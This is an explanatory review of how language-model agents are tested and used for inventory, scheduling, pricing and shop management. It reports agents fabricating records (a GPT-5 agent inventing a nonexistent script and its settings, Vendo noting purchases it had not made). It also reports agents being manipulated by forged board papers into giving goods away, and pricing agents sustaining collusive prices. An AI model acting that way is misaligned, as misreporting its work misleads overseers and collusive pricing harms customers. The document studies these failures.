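standard error of the mean = standard deviation ÷ √(number of runs)

With a coefficient of variation of 45%, the standard error is about 26% of the mean after 3 runs and 8% after 30. The 95% confidence interval is roughly ±17% of the mean after 30 runs. After 3 runs it is more than ±100%, because so few runs also give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation, whose true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured figure.

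Comparing two agents takes even more runs. Researchers would need about 320 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in average cost, if both agents were as variable as GPT-5 mini. Few studies in this field use nearly that many, so small differences between models are best ignored.

Repeating one demand sequence many times measures the agent's randomness but not how it would do in a different year. AutoVend, for instance, has a single simulated world. When a test covers several sequences,

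variance of the average = demand variance ÷ number of sequences + decision variance ÷ total number of runs

Suppose differences in demand alone give costs a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, and randomness in the agent's decisions adds a separate standard deviation of 45%. If 60 runs are split into 3 demand sequences of 20 runs each, the standard error of the average cost is about 18% of the mean. With 30 sequences of 2 runs each, it is about 8%. Measuring the agent's own randomness requires at least two runs per sequence.

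An agent can also score well on a test only because it suits the particular tasks in it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends splitting the variance further to check for this.

### Rare losses and clipped scores

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that most agent failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic. After 30 runs without a catastrophic failure, the true rate of such failures could still be almost 10%. It takes about 300 runs without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

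The scoring can hide disasters that did happen if it counts every loss as zero. Suppose one policy scores 0.6 in nine runs and −3 in the tenth, while another always scores 0.5. The first policy averages 0.24, so the second is clearly better. If the researchers count the loss as zero, the first policy's average rises to 0.54 and it appears better.

Baek and colleagues clip InventoryBench scores in this way to keep a few problems with very large losses from dominating the average, since a single score could otherwise be as low as −100. This is a real difficulty with 1,320 problems of very different sizes. But clipping favours whichever method loses the most money, and when unsold stock is costly, that is likely to be the one that overstocks. Gemini had stock left over in about three-quarters of weeks when it ordered by itself, so clipping probably raises its average more than the formula's.

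One result suggests that the scoring hides large losses. With stable demand, a four-week lead time and the lowest margin, Gemini on its own averaged 0.015 over eight problems. Scores are clipped at zero, so most of the eight must have earned almost nothing or lost money, and the average doesn't show how much was lost. The researchers could have kept the clipped score and also reported the share of problems that ended in a loss and the average result for the worst tenth.

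### Assumptions inside the simulator

A simulator that matches past sales can still mispredict what happens when an agent behaves differently from the people who made those sales. Shi and colleagues checked AutoVend's demand model against real machines, but only at normal prices and with products the operators had stocked.

GPT-6.1 Sol probably beat the vending-machine rule by keeping its machines fuller. The researchers chose how much a machine's fullness affects customers rather than estimating it from the sales records. Their square-root formula made products in Sol's machines about 17% more attractive. The gain would have been 8% with a fourth root, and zero if customers don't care how full a machine is. Rerunning the test with several strengths of this effect would show whether Sol still wins.

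### Whether models already know the Beer Game

The Beer Game has been in textbooks for decades, so the training data of any large model probably includes descriptions of it. Some of what a model learns from them is legitimate, such as counting goods in transit, which is also useful in a real warehouse. The fact that customer demand jumps from 4 to 8 in week 5 and then stays there is useful only in the test. Descriptions of how badly people play could even do harm if the model imitates them.

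Researchers have argued over this problem in a different game, where players gradually settle on a shared name for something. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) tested whether models could identify the type of game and predict its outcome from the prompt alone, and argued that disguising the prompt is unlikely to stop models from recognising the game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answered that recognising a game is different from recalling its result, since nothing in the game determines which name will win.

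That defence works less well for the Beer Game, which has a known good strategy and which people famously play badly. The reply accepts that games of this kind are more exposed to the objection. In its own informal tests of one such game, where one player offers another a share of some money, most models gave the published literature as the basis for their choices.

Researchers can look for such knowledge in a model's written justifications. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets, searched 1,800 justifications per model for words that would suggest it. OpenAI's o3 used "laboratory" 311 times and occasionally named a researcher known for such experiments. Only one other model used any of the words, and rarely. Researchers could just as easily search for "Sterman" or "bullwhip" in a Beer Game. Finding nothing would prove little, because such knowledge can affect a model's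 decisions without appearing in its justifications.

Zhang and colleagues had models replay nine published operations experiments, including the newsvendor game and a bullwhip study. The models mostly reproduced the main effects but missed the spread and the extremes of people's decisions. One would expect this if the models had been trained on the papers' conclusions, but the evidence is indirect and there are other possible explanations.

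Altered versions of the test questions give better evidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that most of the six models it tested became less accurate when general-knowledge questions were reworded. In law and ethics, accuracy fell by an average of 20 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly. By contrast, *A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave largely consistent answers when tests of 18 human biases were presented in their standard wording and again as inventory or other operations problems. Either the models were not relying on the exact wording, or they recognised the old problem in its new form.

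Yang and colleagues changed the Beer Game itself. Their agent plays only the retailer, fixed rules run the other companies, and demand steps from 100 to 400. Numbers memorized from the standard game are useless in this version, but a model could still rely on the pattern of a single jump in demand. A stricter test would sometimes have demand fall, change twice or stay constant, and would use new delays and costs.

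The altered game may also be harder, so a higher cost doesn't by itself prove that the model had memorised the original. Researchers should retune the formula for each version and check whether the gap between the model and the formula widens. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a complementary method for economic games. It draws the payoffs at random, keeps them fixed while changing the story around them, and checks whether a model's behaviour in some stories predicts its behaviour in others. None of the Beer Game studies described so far uses either method, so how much of the models' performance comes from memorisation is still unknown.

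### Measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of an agent's reliability in four groups. They tested them on web research and customer service, but most have an obvious counterpart in ordering:

| Property | How the researchers tested it | Possible test for an ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five identical runs of every task | Spread of orders and costs between runs |
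| Robustness | Five rewordings, faults in 20% of cases, renamed or reordered data | Change in cost after a rewording or a missing stock figure |
| Predictability | The model's confidence compared with its results | Whether low confidence picks out the costly orders |
| Safety | Frequency of broken rules multiplied by their severity | Blocked orders and what they would have cost |

Most models coped well with technical faults, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Ordering agents may have the same weakness, since rewording the goal raised Qwen's costs in the Beer Game by 70%. Newer models are better at estimating how often they are right overall, but on the web research tasks they have not become better at identifying which of their answers are wrong. A firm therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to flag its own bad orders without testing whether it can.

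A faulty test can distort all of these measures. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service test. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the models looked more accurate and their confidence looked better justified. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as mistakes, so an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident.

The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a good average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and combines none of the measures. It sets a minimum acceptable result before the first run, so a firm can't lower its standards after seeing the scores.

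### Testing an agent on a firm's own records

A firm can avoid some of these problems by testing the agent on the firm's own historical data. For each day in a past period, such as last March, a program gives the agent only the information the firm had at the time, records the agent's order and calculates what that order would have cost.

The main difficulty is that recorded sales miss any demand beyond what the shop had in stock. If 30 customers wanted a product and the shop had 20, the shop recorded 20 sales. An agent that stocks 30 in the replay ends the day with ten units apparently unsold, so its score falls even though it stocked the right amount. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) explains that the missing demand follows a pattern, because the records cap demand on the busiest days at the shop's past stock level. InventoryBench avoids the problem by revealing full demand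 even when the shop runs out, but a real shop seldom has that information.

*Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) proves that records from a high stock target are enough to calculate the cost of any lower target. Records from a low target aren't enough to calculate the cost of a higher one, because nobody knows how many more units would have sold. A firm that often ran out of stock can therefore test an agent that orders less than it did, but can't fairly test one that orders more. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) notes that a firm also may not know how long a delivery would have taken in a week when it placed no order.

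*InvEvolve* (2026) offers a partial repair. It uses 365 days of sales as history and the next 30 days as the test. It drops products that sold nothing on at least a fifth of days, and estimates the missing demand on days when stock had probably run out.

The model's training data may also include the outcomes of the past events used to test it. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, warn that a model trained in 2024 may have learned how shares moved between 2018 and 2020. In an example from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model's training data probably included both the July 2020 news of a loan to Kodak and reports of the jump in Kodak's share price. A shop's private sales are much less likely to be in the training data, but a test that replays March 2020 would still overstate the ability of any model trained on text about the pandemic.

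One remedy is to hide names and dates, as in the "blindfolded" trading tests that *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes. But an agent that can't see the product or the month can't use the knowledge that swimwear sells in spring. A better test uses months after the model's training data end.

A firm could run the following test:

1. Choose about 30 products and a recent period that the model's training data don't cover. Set up the formula using only earlier records.
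2. Mark the days when stock ran out, and prepare a low and a high estimate of the demand missing from each.
3. Before the first run, write down the worst acceptable average cost, cost in the worst tenth of runs, and number of blocked orders.
4. Compare the agent with the formula and with the orders the firm actually placed. Give the agent and the formula nothing that the firm learned later.
5. Run the agent at least twice on every product, and more often where the results differ widely. Count failed calls separately, and use the formula's order whenever one occurs.
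6. Repeat some runs with reworded instructions, a late delivery and a missing stock figure.
7. Compare total costs, including model fees, under both demand estimates. If the winner depends on the estimate, the records can't settle the question.

Even a careful replay assumes that nobody else would have acted differently. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026), for example, states the assumption that demand stays the same when the stocking policy changes. In practice, regular customers who keep finding an empty shelf may stop coming, and a supplier that receives erratic orders may start to deliver late. A replay also contains only the emergencies that occurred in the chosen months.

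*On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) concludes that a manager who sees only sales has to experiment. An agent that passes the replay could therefore order a few cheap, durable products for several months, within fixed limits, while the formula orders the rest. The firm should pick those products at random, because a manager would tend to give the agent the easy ones.

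## Do the findings hold for scheduling, pricing and other decisions?

The lessons from inventory may not apply to scheduling, pricing and other decisions, so each kind needs its own evidence. A shop that orders 40 units when 30 would have been best loses some money but can still place the order, but a factory can't follow a schedule that puts two jobs on one machine at the same time. A pricing agent has to deal with rivals who react to it, and a hospital has to weigh patients' time against that of its staff.

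### Valid schedules and good schedules

Suppose a furniture workshop has one saw, one paint booth and three pieces to finish:

| Piece | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Saw, 2 hours | Paint, 4 hours |
| Table | Saw, 3 hours | Paint, 2 hours |
| Shelf | Paint, 3 hours | Saw, 2 hours |

A planner proposes to saw the chair from hour 0 to 2, the table from 2 to 5 and the shelf from 5 to 7, and to use the paint booth for the shelf from 0 to 3, the chair from 2 to 6 and the table from 6 to 8. Every piece goes through its steps in the right order, and the work ends at hour 8. But the schedule is invalid because the booth would hold both the shelf and the chair between hours 2 and 3. If the chair waits until hour 3, the work ends at hour 9, an hour later than in the invalid schedule. No valid schedule can finish sooner, because the booth has nine hours of painting to do.

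A valid schedule can also be very slow. Finishing each piece before starting the next breaks no rule but takes 16 hours. Researchers therefore measure feasibility (the share of schedules that break no rule) separately from how long the schedules take.

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, described 1,132 standard scheduling problems in words and asked 13 models to write the schedules without tools or code. GPT-5.5 did best, with 55.9% of its schedules valid, while the models averaged 15.2%. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 98% of factory problems like the workshop's, 22% of projects whose tasks share limited resources, and only one of 21 university timetabling problems.

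The number of constraints helps explain the failures. The factory problems, called job shops, contain about 700 on average. A model that satisfied each constraint 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a valid schedule only about half the time.

Seven of the 13 models did not produce a single valid schedule for the 262 job-shop problems. A dispatching rule always produces a valid schedule because it can't double-book a machine, although the schedule may take longer than necessary to complete. One such rule starts the waiting job with the shortest next step whenever a machine becomes free.

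GPT-5.5's valid schedules were usually good, with a median cost 10.5% above the best known. The mean gap was 741% because a few schedules were extremely poor. Nurse rosters probably account for much of that high mean, since weaker models that solved almost only nurse rosters had average gaps of more than 1,000%.

As in the Beer Game, wording affected the results. Sharma and Sharma changed the names and phrasing in 470 of the problems and reordered the constraints, but kept the underlying problems the same. GPT-5.5's share of valid schedules fell from 84% to 61.5%. It fell from 82% to 20% on the shared-resource projects but stayed at 98% on job shops.

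### When the model writes a program instead

Sharma and Sharma also had nine of the models write a program to solve each of the reworded problems. The table shows the share of valid schedules for five of them:

| Model | All problems, written directly | All problems, by program | Job shops, written directly | Job shops, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 39.6% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.2% | 27.0% | 0% | 96% |
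| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.9% | 20.6% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 32.1% | 27.5% | 24% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.9% | 6.0% | 0% | 6% |

When they wrote a program, all nine models did better on job-shop scheduling, but six did worse overall. Job-shop scheduling is a textbook problem with a standard formulation, whereas a nurse roster has many special rules that a program can leave out. This fits the earlier evidence that a solver helps only if the formulation is right. The comparison did not include GPT-5.5.

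A model can also write a reusable scheduling method. In *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025), a model developed dispatching rules for a single machine whose jobs have due dates. One of its programs, which was not the best performer, contained conditions similar to those a researcher published in 1969.

A year later, coding agents were competing with commercial solvers. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a problem with 100 jobs, each passing through 1,000 machines. The longest job takes 522,298 time units, so no schedule can be shorter than that.

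In the best session, the agent began with a simple greedy schedule 593,321 units long. It wrote four programs that tried to shorten the schedule directly, but they barely improved it. After 42 minutes, it wrote a program that fixed a target finishing time T instead. A job whose steps take L units in total has T − L units to spare, so each step must start within T − L units of its earliest possible time. The program moved steps around inside these windows until no machine had two at once, then lowered T and tried again. Its first version found a schedule of 540,999 units in about a minute. The session reached 527,000 units and cost $10 in model fees.

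Albrecht and colleagues then ran the program unchanged on ten problems of the same type, giving it and two commercial solvers 16 processor cores for 30 minutes. Its schedules averaged 0.53% above the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.30% for Hexaly and 3.79% for IBM's CP Optimizer.

Results varied widely between agent sessions, as they had with the ordering agents. Of 16 sessions on the first problem, one produced no schedule and the others ended between 527,000 and 554,332. But a saved program is repeatable. When the researchers reran another agent-written program with the same random seed, it produced the same schedule. A firm could therefore run several sessions, test the resulting programs and use the best one.

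However, the program may not suit a different problem. In one set of 21 problems where robots carry jobs between machines but processing takes much longer than travel, a method based on CP Optimizer beat the agent's program on 20 and tied on the other. The researchers also chose large problems with a regular structure, which the agents exploited, and ran the commercial solvers with standard models and default settings. Real factories are often less regular. Even so, this is much better evidence for letting a model design the method than for letting it write each day's schedule.

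### Weighing patients' time against staff time

A clinic that books appointments close together keeps its doctor busy but makes patients wait. Wider spacing leaves the doctor idle between patients and can push the session past closing time. A solver can balance these goals only if someone gives each a weight.

In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems...*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents could supply the weights. Three agents, all running the small model Qwen3.5-4B, represented patient intake, the doctor and the scheduler. For each of ten invented clinics, the agents rated the importance of patients' waiting, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers repeated each request 20 times and also varied the descriptions, for example by lengthening the average wait.

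At first the ratings made sense. Agents cared more about waiting when waits were longer, and each gave more weight to its own role's concern than the others did. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds, either by exchanging scores alone or by also exchanging arguments:

| Measure | Before discussion | After exchanging scores | After exchanging arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in waiting score when waits are longer | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
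| Rise in overtime score when overtime is higher | 2.51 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Role differences in the expected direction, out of 12 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Role differences clearly reversed, out of 12 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Discussion removed much of the reason for having separate agents. In the last two rounds of argument, agents cited one another in 96% of valid replies. When waits were long, only 9% of valid replies listed the average wait among the facts used. Simply averaging the scores preserved the differences between roles, because averaging moves scores closer together without changing their order.

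To see how the weights affected decisions, Boresta and colleagues used them to schedule seven patients in a five-hour session. Of the 120 possible schedules, only five combinations of results were not worse than another on some goal without being better on any:

| Option | Total waiting, minutes | Idle time, minutes | Overtime, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 38 | 29 |
| B | 23 | 25 | 16 |
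| C | 50 | 15 | 6 |
| D | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 86 | 0 | 0 |

The solver chose schedule B when it used the average weights that agents gave after arguing about clinics with long waits, and schedule C when it used those for clinics with high overtime. Compared with B, C adds 27 minutes of waiting and saves 10 minutes each of idle time and overtime. When the researchers had the solver guard against the least favourable weights in the range the agents gave, it chose B instead of C. This precaution changed the schedule for ten of the 16 sets of weights.

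No calculation can show which of the five options is correct. A shop can measure what a leftover unit costs and at least estimate the profit on a lost sale, but appointment records don't show how many minutes of a patient's time are worth one minute of a doctor's evening. A survey could measure what patients and staff prefer, but they would probably disagree, and somebody would still have to decide whose preference counts more.

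Researchers can at least check whether an agent is consistent. In a second experiment, agents repeatedly chose between two plans for an emergency department's minor injuries unit, one with shorter waits and the other with fewer opening hours to staff. Every pair appeared in both orders. Agents running Qwen3.5-9B usually picked whichever plan came first, and chose the same plan both times for only 19–26% of pairs. Agents running the larger Qwen3.5-27B were consistent for 29–61%. In extra pairs where one plan had both shorter waits and fewer hours to staff, the 9B agents chose the worse plan six times out of 30, while the 27B agents never did.

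A frontier model might be more consistent still. But an agent could be perfectly consistent and still use weights that patients would reject.

### How pricing agents can keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $6. Each day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, as long as it charges no more than $10. If both charge $10, they split the customers evenly and earn $200 each. A shop that drops its price to $9.90 gets every customer and earns $390 that day, but its rival can then cut its price too. If the price war ends with both charging $6.10, each earns $5 a day.

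A shop that expects such a response may decide not to start a price war. Let δ be the value it places on a dollar of profit tomorrow compared with a dollar today. Keeping the high price pays if

200 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 390 + 5δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This is true when δ is at least about 0.49. Two patient sellers can therefore both keep charging $10 without communicating or being told to cooperate.

According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues tested whether language-model agents would reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, in a paper first posted in 2024. The agents did sustain such prices, and the researchers regarded their experiment as the first of its kind. Concern about this kind of collusion is older than language models. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces it to about 2015 and credits a 2020 study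 by Calvano and colleagues, which used simpler learning programs, with making it a major topic.

More recent work shows that the outcome depends on what information the agent receives. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first used agents similar to those of Fish and colleagues. Each agent set a price every period after reading a full record that included its rival's prices. When the two sellers' products differed slightly, prices came close to the level that maximises their joint profit. Prices were lower when the products were identical, but still above the competitive level.

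A second kind of agent saw a summary of its own results and assigned probabilities to different prices, which a program used to pick prices for the next 25 periods. When two of these agents competed to sell identical products, prices fell almost to cost.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find the reason. Whether an agent gave one price or a set of probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices most, although results varied widely across the five runs of each version.

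The agents' notes suggest how this works. Among agents that saw the full record, 94% of notes mentioned an aim such as avoiding a price war or keeping the price high so the rival would follow, compared with 34% for the second kind of agent. Some agents turned down a profitable price cut because the rival might respond. Such notes can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, but here they are consistent with the prices the agents set.

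*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. A seller that is less patient than the others has more to gain from undercutting them, so high prices are harder to sustain. In the example above, one shop with a δ of 0.4 would be enough to start the price war.

This is a good reason to doubt that the laboratory results will appear everywhere, but differences between agents don't guarantee competition. When Bichler and colleagues paired two different kinds of agent, one sometimes posted a high price while the other stayed just below it, and both earned more than they would have at competitive prices. But when an agent posted a high price against a fast-learning conventional algorithm, the algorithm stayed slightly cheaper and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods, and the agent eventually gave up its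 high price.

Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, so the question already matters in practice. A firm can't predict how a pricing agent will behave from the model and prompt alone, because adding rivals' prices to the data may change its behaviour. Profit is also a misleading test score for pricing agents. A stock agent can raise profit by cutting waste, which harms no one, but a pricing agent can raise it by charging customers more, and competition authorities may object.

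### Diagnosing a fault and changing a live system

Companies also use agents to run computer systems and networks. Suppose a website slows down just after a software update. An agent can search the logs, identify the update as the likely cause and suggest going back to the previous version. If it has permission, it can also restore that version itself.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 on language-model agents for network and IT operations. They found fairly strong evidence that agents can use operational tools to retrieve information and diagnose faults. The evidence was much less complete the closer agents came to changing a live system.

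Success at diagnosis doesn't show that an agent can safely make changes. A wrong diagnosis wastes some of an engineer's time, but a wrong change can take down the whole site. Even a correct new configuration can interrupt service while it replaces the old one. Tests of diagnosis also don't show whether the agent can undo its change.

Bilal and colleagues describe a ladder of autonomy. At each level, a firm specifies what the agent may read, what it may change and which checks it can't bypass. For example, an agent may be allowed to draft a change but not apply it. Before a change goes live, separate software checks that it doesn't break any policy or cut off any part of the network. The system then tries the change on a small part of the service and reverses it automatically if problems appear.

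Network engineers already had much of this checking software before language models arrived. A shop could use the same approach by letting an agent read suppliers' emails and draft orders long before allowing it to send any. Even if the agent had a good record of finding late deliveries, that would not by itself justify letting it spend money.

### Answers to compute and values to choose

A program can check whether a schedule is valid and measure how long it takes. For many problems, it can also calculate a limit that no schedule can beat. These tests can give people reason to trust a schedule, whether a person or an agent produced it. They can't justify the weights in the clinic's schedule, because the weights express whose time matters more.

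Many real decisions combine calculation and judgement. A solver can reduce the clinic's 120 schedules to five, but someone must still choose among them. In pricing, a firm can estimate which price earns the most, but whether it should use an agent that keeps prices high is a question of law and fairness. Even the cost of a lost sale can include a judgement about how much a disappointed customer matters.

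Scheduling offers the most encouraging results for supporters of letting a capable model decide. Agents have beaten commercial solvers on some very hard problems, and stronger models should beat them on more. But the agents did this by writing programs that others could test, and making models more capable won't settle how much weight patients should get.

The case for leaving the calculation to a solver is stronger in scheduling than in inventory, because one broken rule can make a whole plan useless. An agent can write the solver, so a commercial product isn't necessary. But if the agent chose the weights mainly because of the order in which it saw the options, the solver will still find the best schedule for those weights, and nothing in the result will show that they were poorly chosen.

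Combining formula, model and human judgement makes most sense where values conflict. The earlier finding that people can make a strong AI's decisions worse applies to tasks with a measurable result, so it is no reason to take the choice between waiting and overtime away from the people responsible for the clinic. The solver could show them the five options, and a language model could explain what each would mean for patients and staff. They could then choose without inventing numerical weights.

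## What goes wrong when an agent is connected to a real business

Simulations leave out customers who haggle and invoices that someone has to pay. Project Vend is probably the best-documented attempt to let language models run real businesses. In it, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put agents in charge of small office shops.

### Project Vend

The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. In early 2025 an agent nicknamed Claudius, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

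Anthropic reports that Claudius kept track of its stock, ordered more when products ran low and quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but was worse at setting prices. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many of these cubes and priced them below what it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sell for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

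Employees also talked Claudius into offering discount codes and free products. One pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines run by agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the machines had sold over $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck and store credits worth $50 each. When a customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and then let the customer pay with the new credit.

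When somebody questioned the happy hour, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders that were still pending. An agent that could pay suppliers directly might have discovered the loss only after paying them.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results in the second phase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Newer models ran the shops, the agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and customers could pay before it ordered. Anthropic counts among the most effective changes a fixed procedure that required the agent to research both price and delivery time before quoting either. Its quoted prices became higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic.

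The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, while staff were getting tired of haggling. The agent also couldn't make payments, so a person still checked every purchase.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of this agent, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Both agents were ready to agree a price for 400 pounds of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

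### The newsroom trial

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agents, as Wilkins recounts in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. The shopkeeper started with $1,000. At first a person approved its purchases, but later it could place orders of up to $80 without approval.

The agent refused odd requests until about 70 journalists joined its Slack channel. After 140 messages, one of them persuaded it to give everything away for two hours. Another convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy. The chief executive agent stopped the giveaway, but the first journalist came back with forged papers in which the board suspended the chief executive agent's powers, and everything became free again. The business's purchases included wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, and it was about $1,000 in debt when the trial ended after three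 weeks.

The $80 limit applied only to the agent's purchases, so the agent could still set every price to zero. A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit didn't work.

The journalists were trying to break the system, which most shoppers would never do. But in a shop that is open to the public, one customer who tries is enough to cause trouble, because a discount code that works soon spreads.

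Newer agents may be harder to fool. Before a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that had to buy supplies for the event. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper and refused requests for firearms and marijuana. This is weak evidence, because it includes only one rejected forgery and a model has more reason to be suspicious of a request for a gun than of a request for a free snack.

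### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Luna, the agent in charge, runs mainly on Claude. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers among Luna's responsibilities. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

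Five months later, $60,000 was left and revenue was far below even the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The store stocked an odd mixture of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and very few snacks.

Some of the $40,000 probably went to opening costs, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna over-ordered, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), but its larger problem seems to be its choice of products. In most research on ordering agents, the product is fixed in advance, but no ordering rule can make a shop succeed if few people want what it sells.

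The Stockholm café opened in the same month under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, gives its budget as $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Lichtenberg reports that the café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

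Mona did worse at daily ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs' own account, which Willison (2026) quotes, also lists 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

The café was still losing money in November, though its early results had looked good to some observers. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) covered the first two weeks. By early May the café had taken about $5,700, or more than $200 a day, but it had spent over $16,000, partly on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost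 at least as much as the café took in. Curiosity probably brought many of the first customers, so a two-week trial would have been very misleading.

Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Fortune that simple businesses suit agents best. He doesn't think people could do much better than the agent now running the vending machine at Anthropic, although Fortune's article gives no accounts to support this. Cafés and shops are messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

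### Large firms

Large firms have published much less detail about what their agents do. Alibaba's replenishment system makes final decisions, but it uses purpose-built algorithms rather than a general language model, and Gieger and Metzger cite only forecasts of savings.

To be useful, a report from a large firm would have to state whether the agent places orders or only proposes them, how often staff change its proposals, and how costs changed on similar products without the agent. The number of orders handled doesn't help, because it would be the same whether the agent acts alone or a buyer corrects every proposal.

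### How a small fault becomes a loss

Other firms may soon repeat these experiments with their own money. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents access to a company's email, phone, bank account and web browser. The same few faults could cause trouble in almost any business that uses Pion.

Agents can lose track of what they have bought. During the Fortune test, Vendo noted that it had bought items when it hadn't. An agent that later reads such a note has no reason to order the item, and the shortage stays hidden until somebody looks for the goods. Vendo ended up ordering everything the night before the conference. Mona instead bought the same things again, which Andon Labs' staff believe happened because old orders had dropped out of the text the model could see.

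A reordering formula would do no better than an agent if the stock records were wrong. Suppose a shop's records show a total of 15 units on hand and on order, but thieves have taken 10. A rule that orders up to a target of 20 will order 5 units instead of the 15 needed. The remedy is to build the records from receipts and counted deliveries, in a database the agent can read but not edit. Asking the agent is not a reliable check. A GPT-5 agent told Andon Labs' staff that it used a script to fill Amazon shopping baskets, but no such script existed. When the staff doubted this, the agent gave them a name and settings for the script.

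Customers can persuade an agent to change a price by making a claim that it accepts without proof, and other customers then ask for the same deal. Both Anthropic and Andon Labs blame this on training that rewards models for being helpful. Suppliers can exploit the same weakness by inventing a price rise that starts tomorrow or a minimum order of 500 units. In the E-Commerce Bench simulation, agents kept buying from suppliers who had already cheated them.

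A second agent with the same weakness gives little protection. A price floor in the checkout software would have stopped the $1 Cybertruck regardless of the agent's reasoning, but the shop would then need a person to approve genuine clearance sales below the floor.

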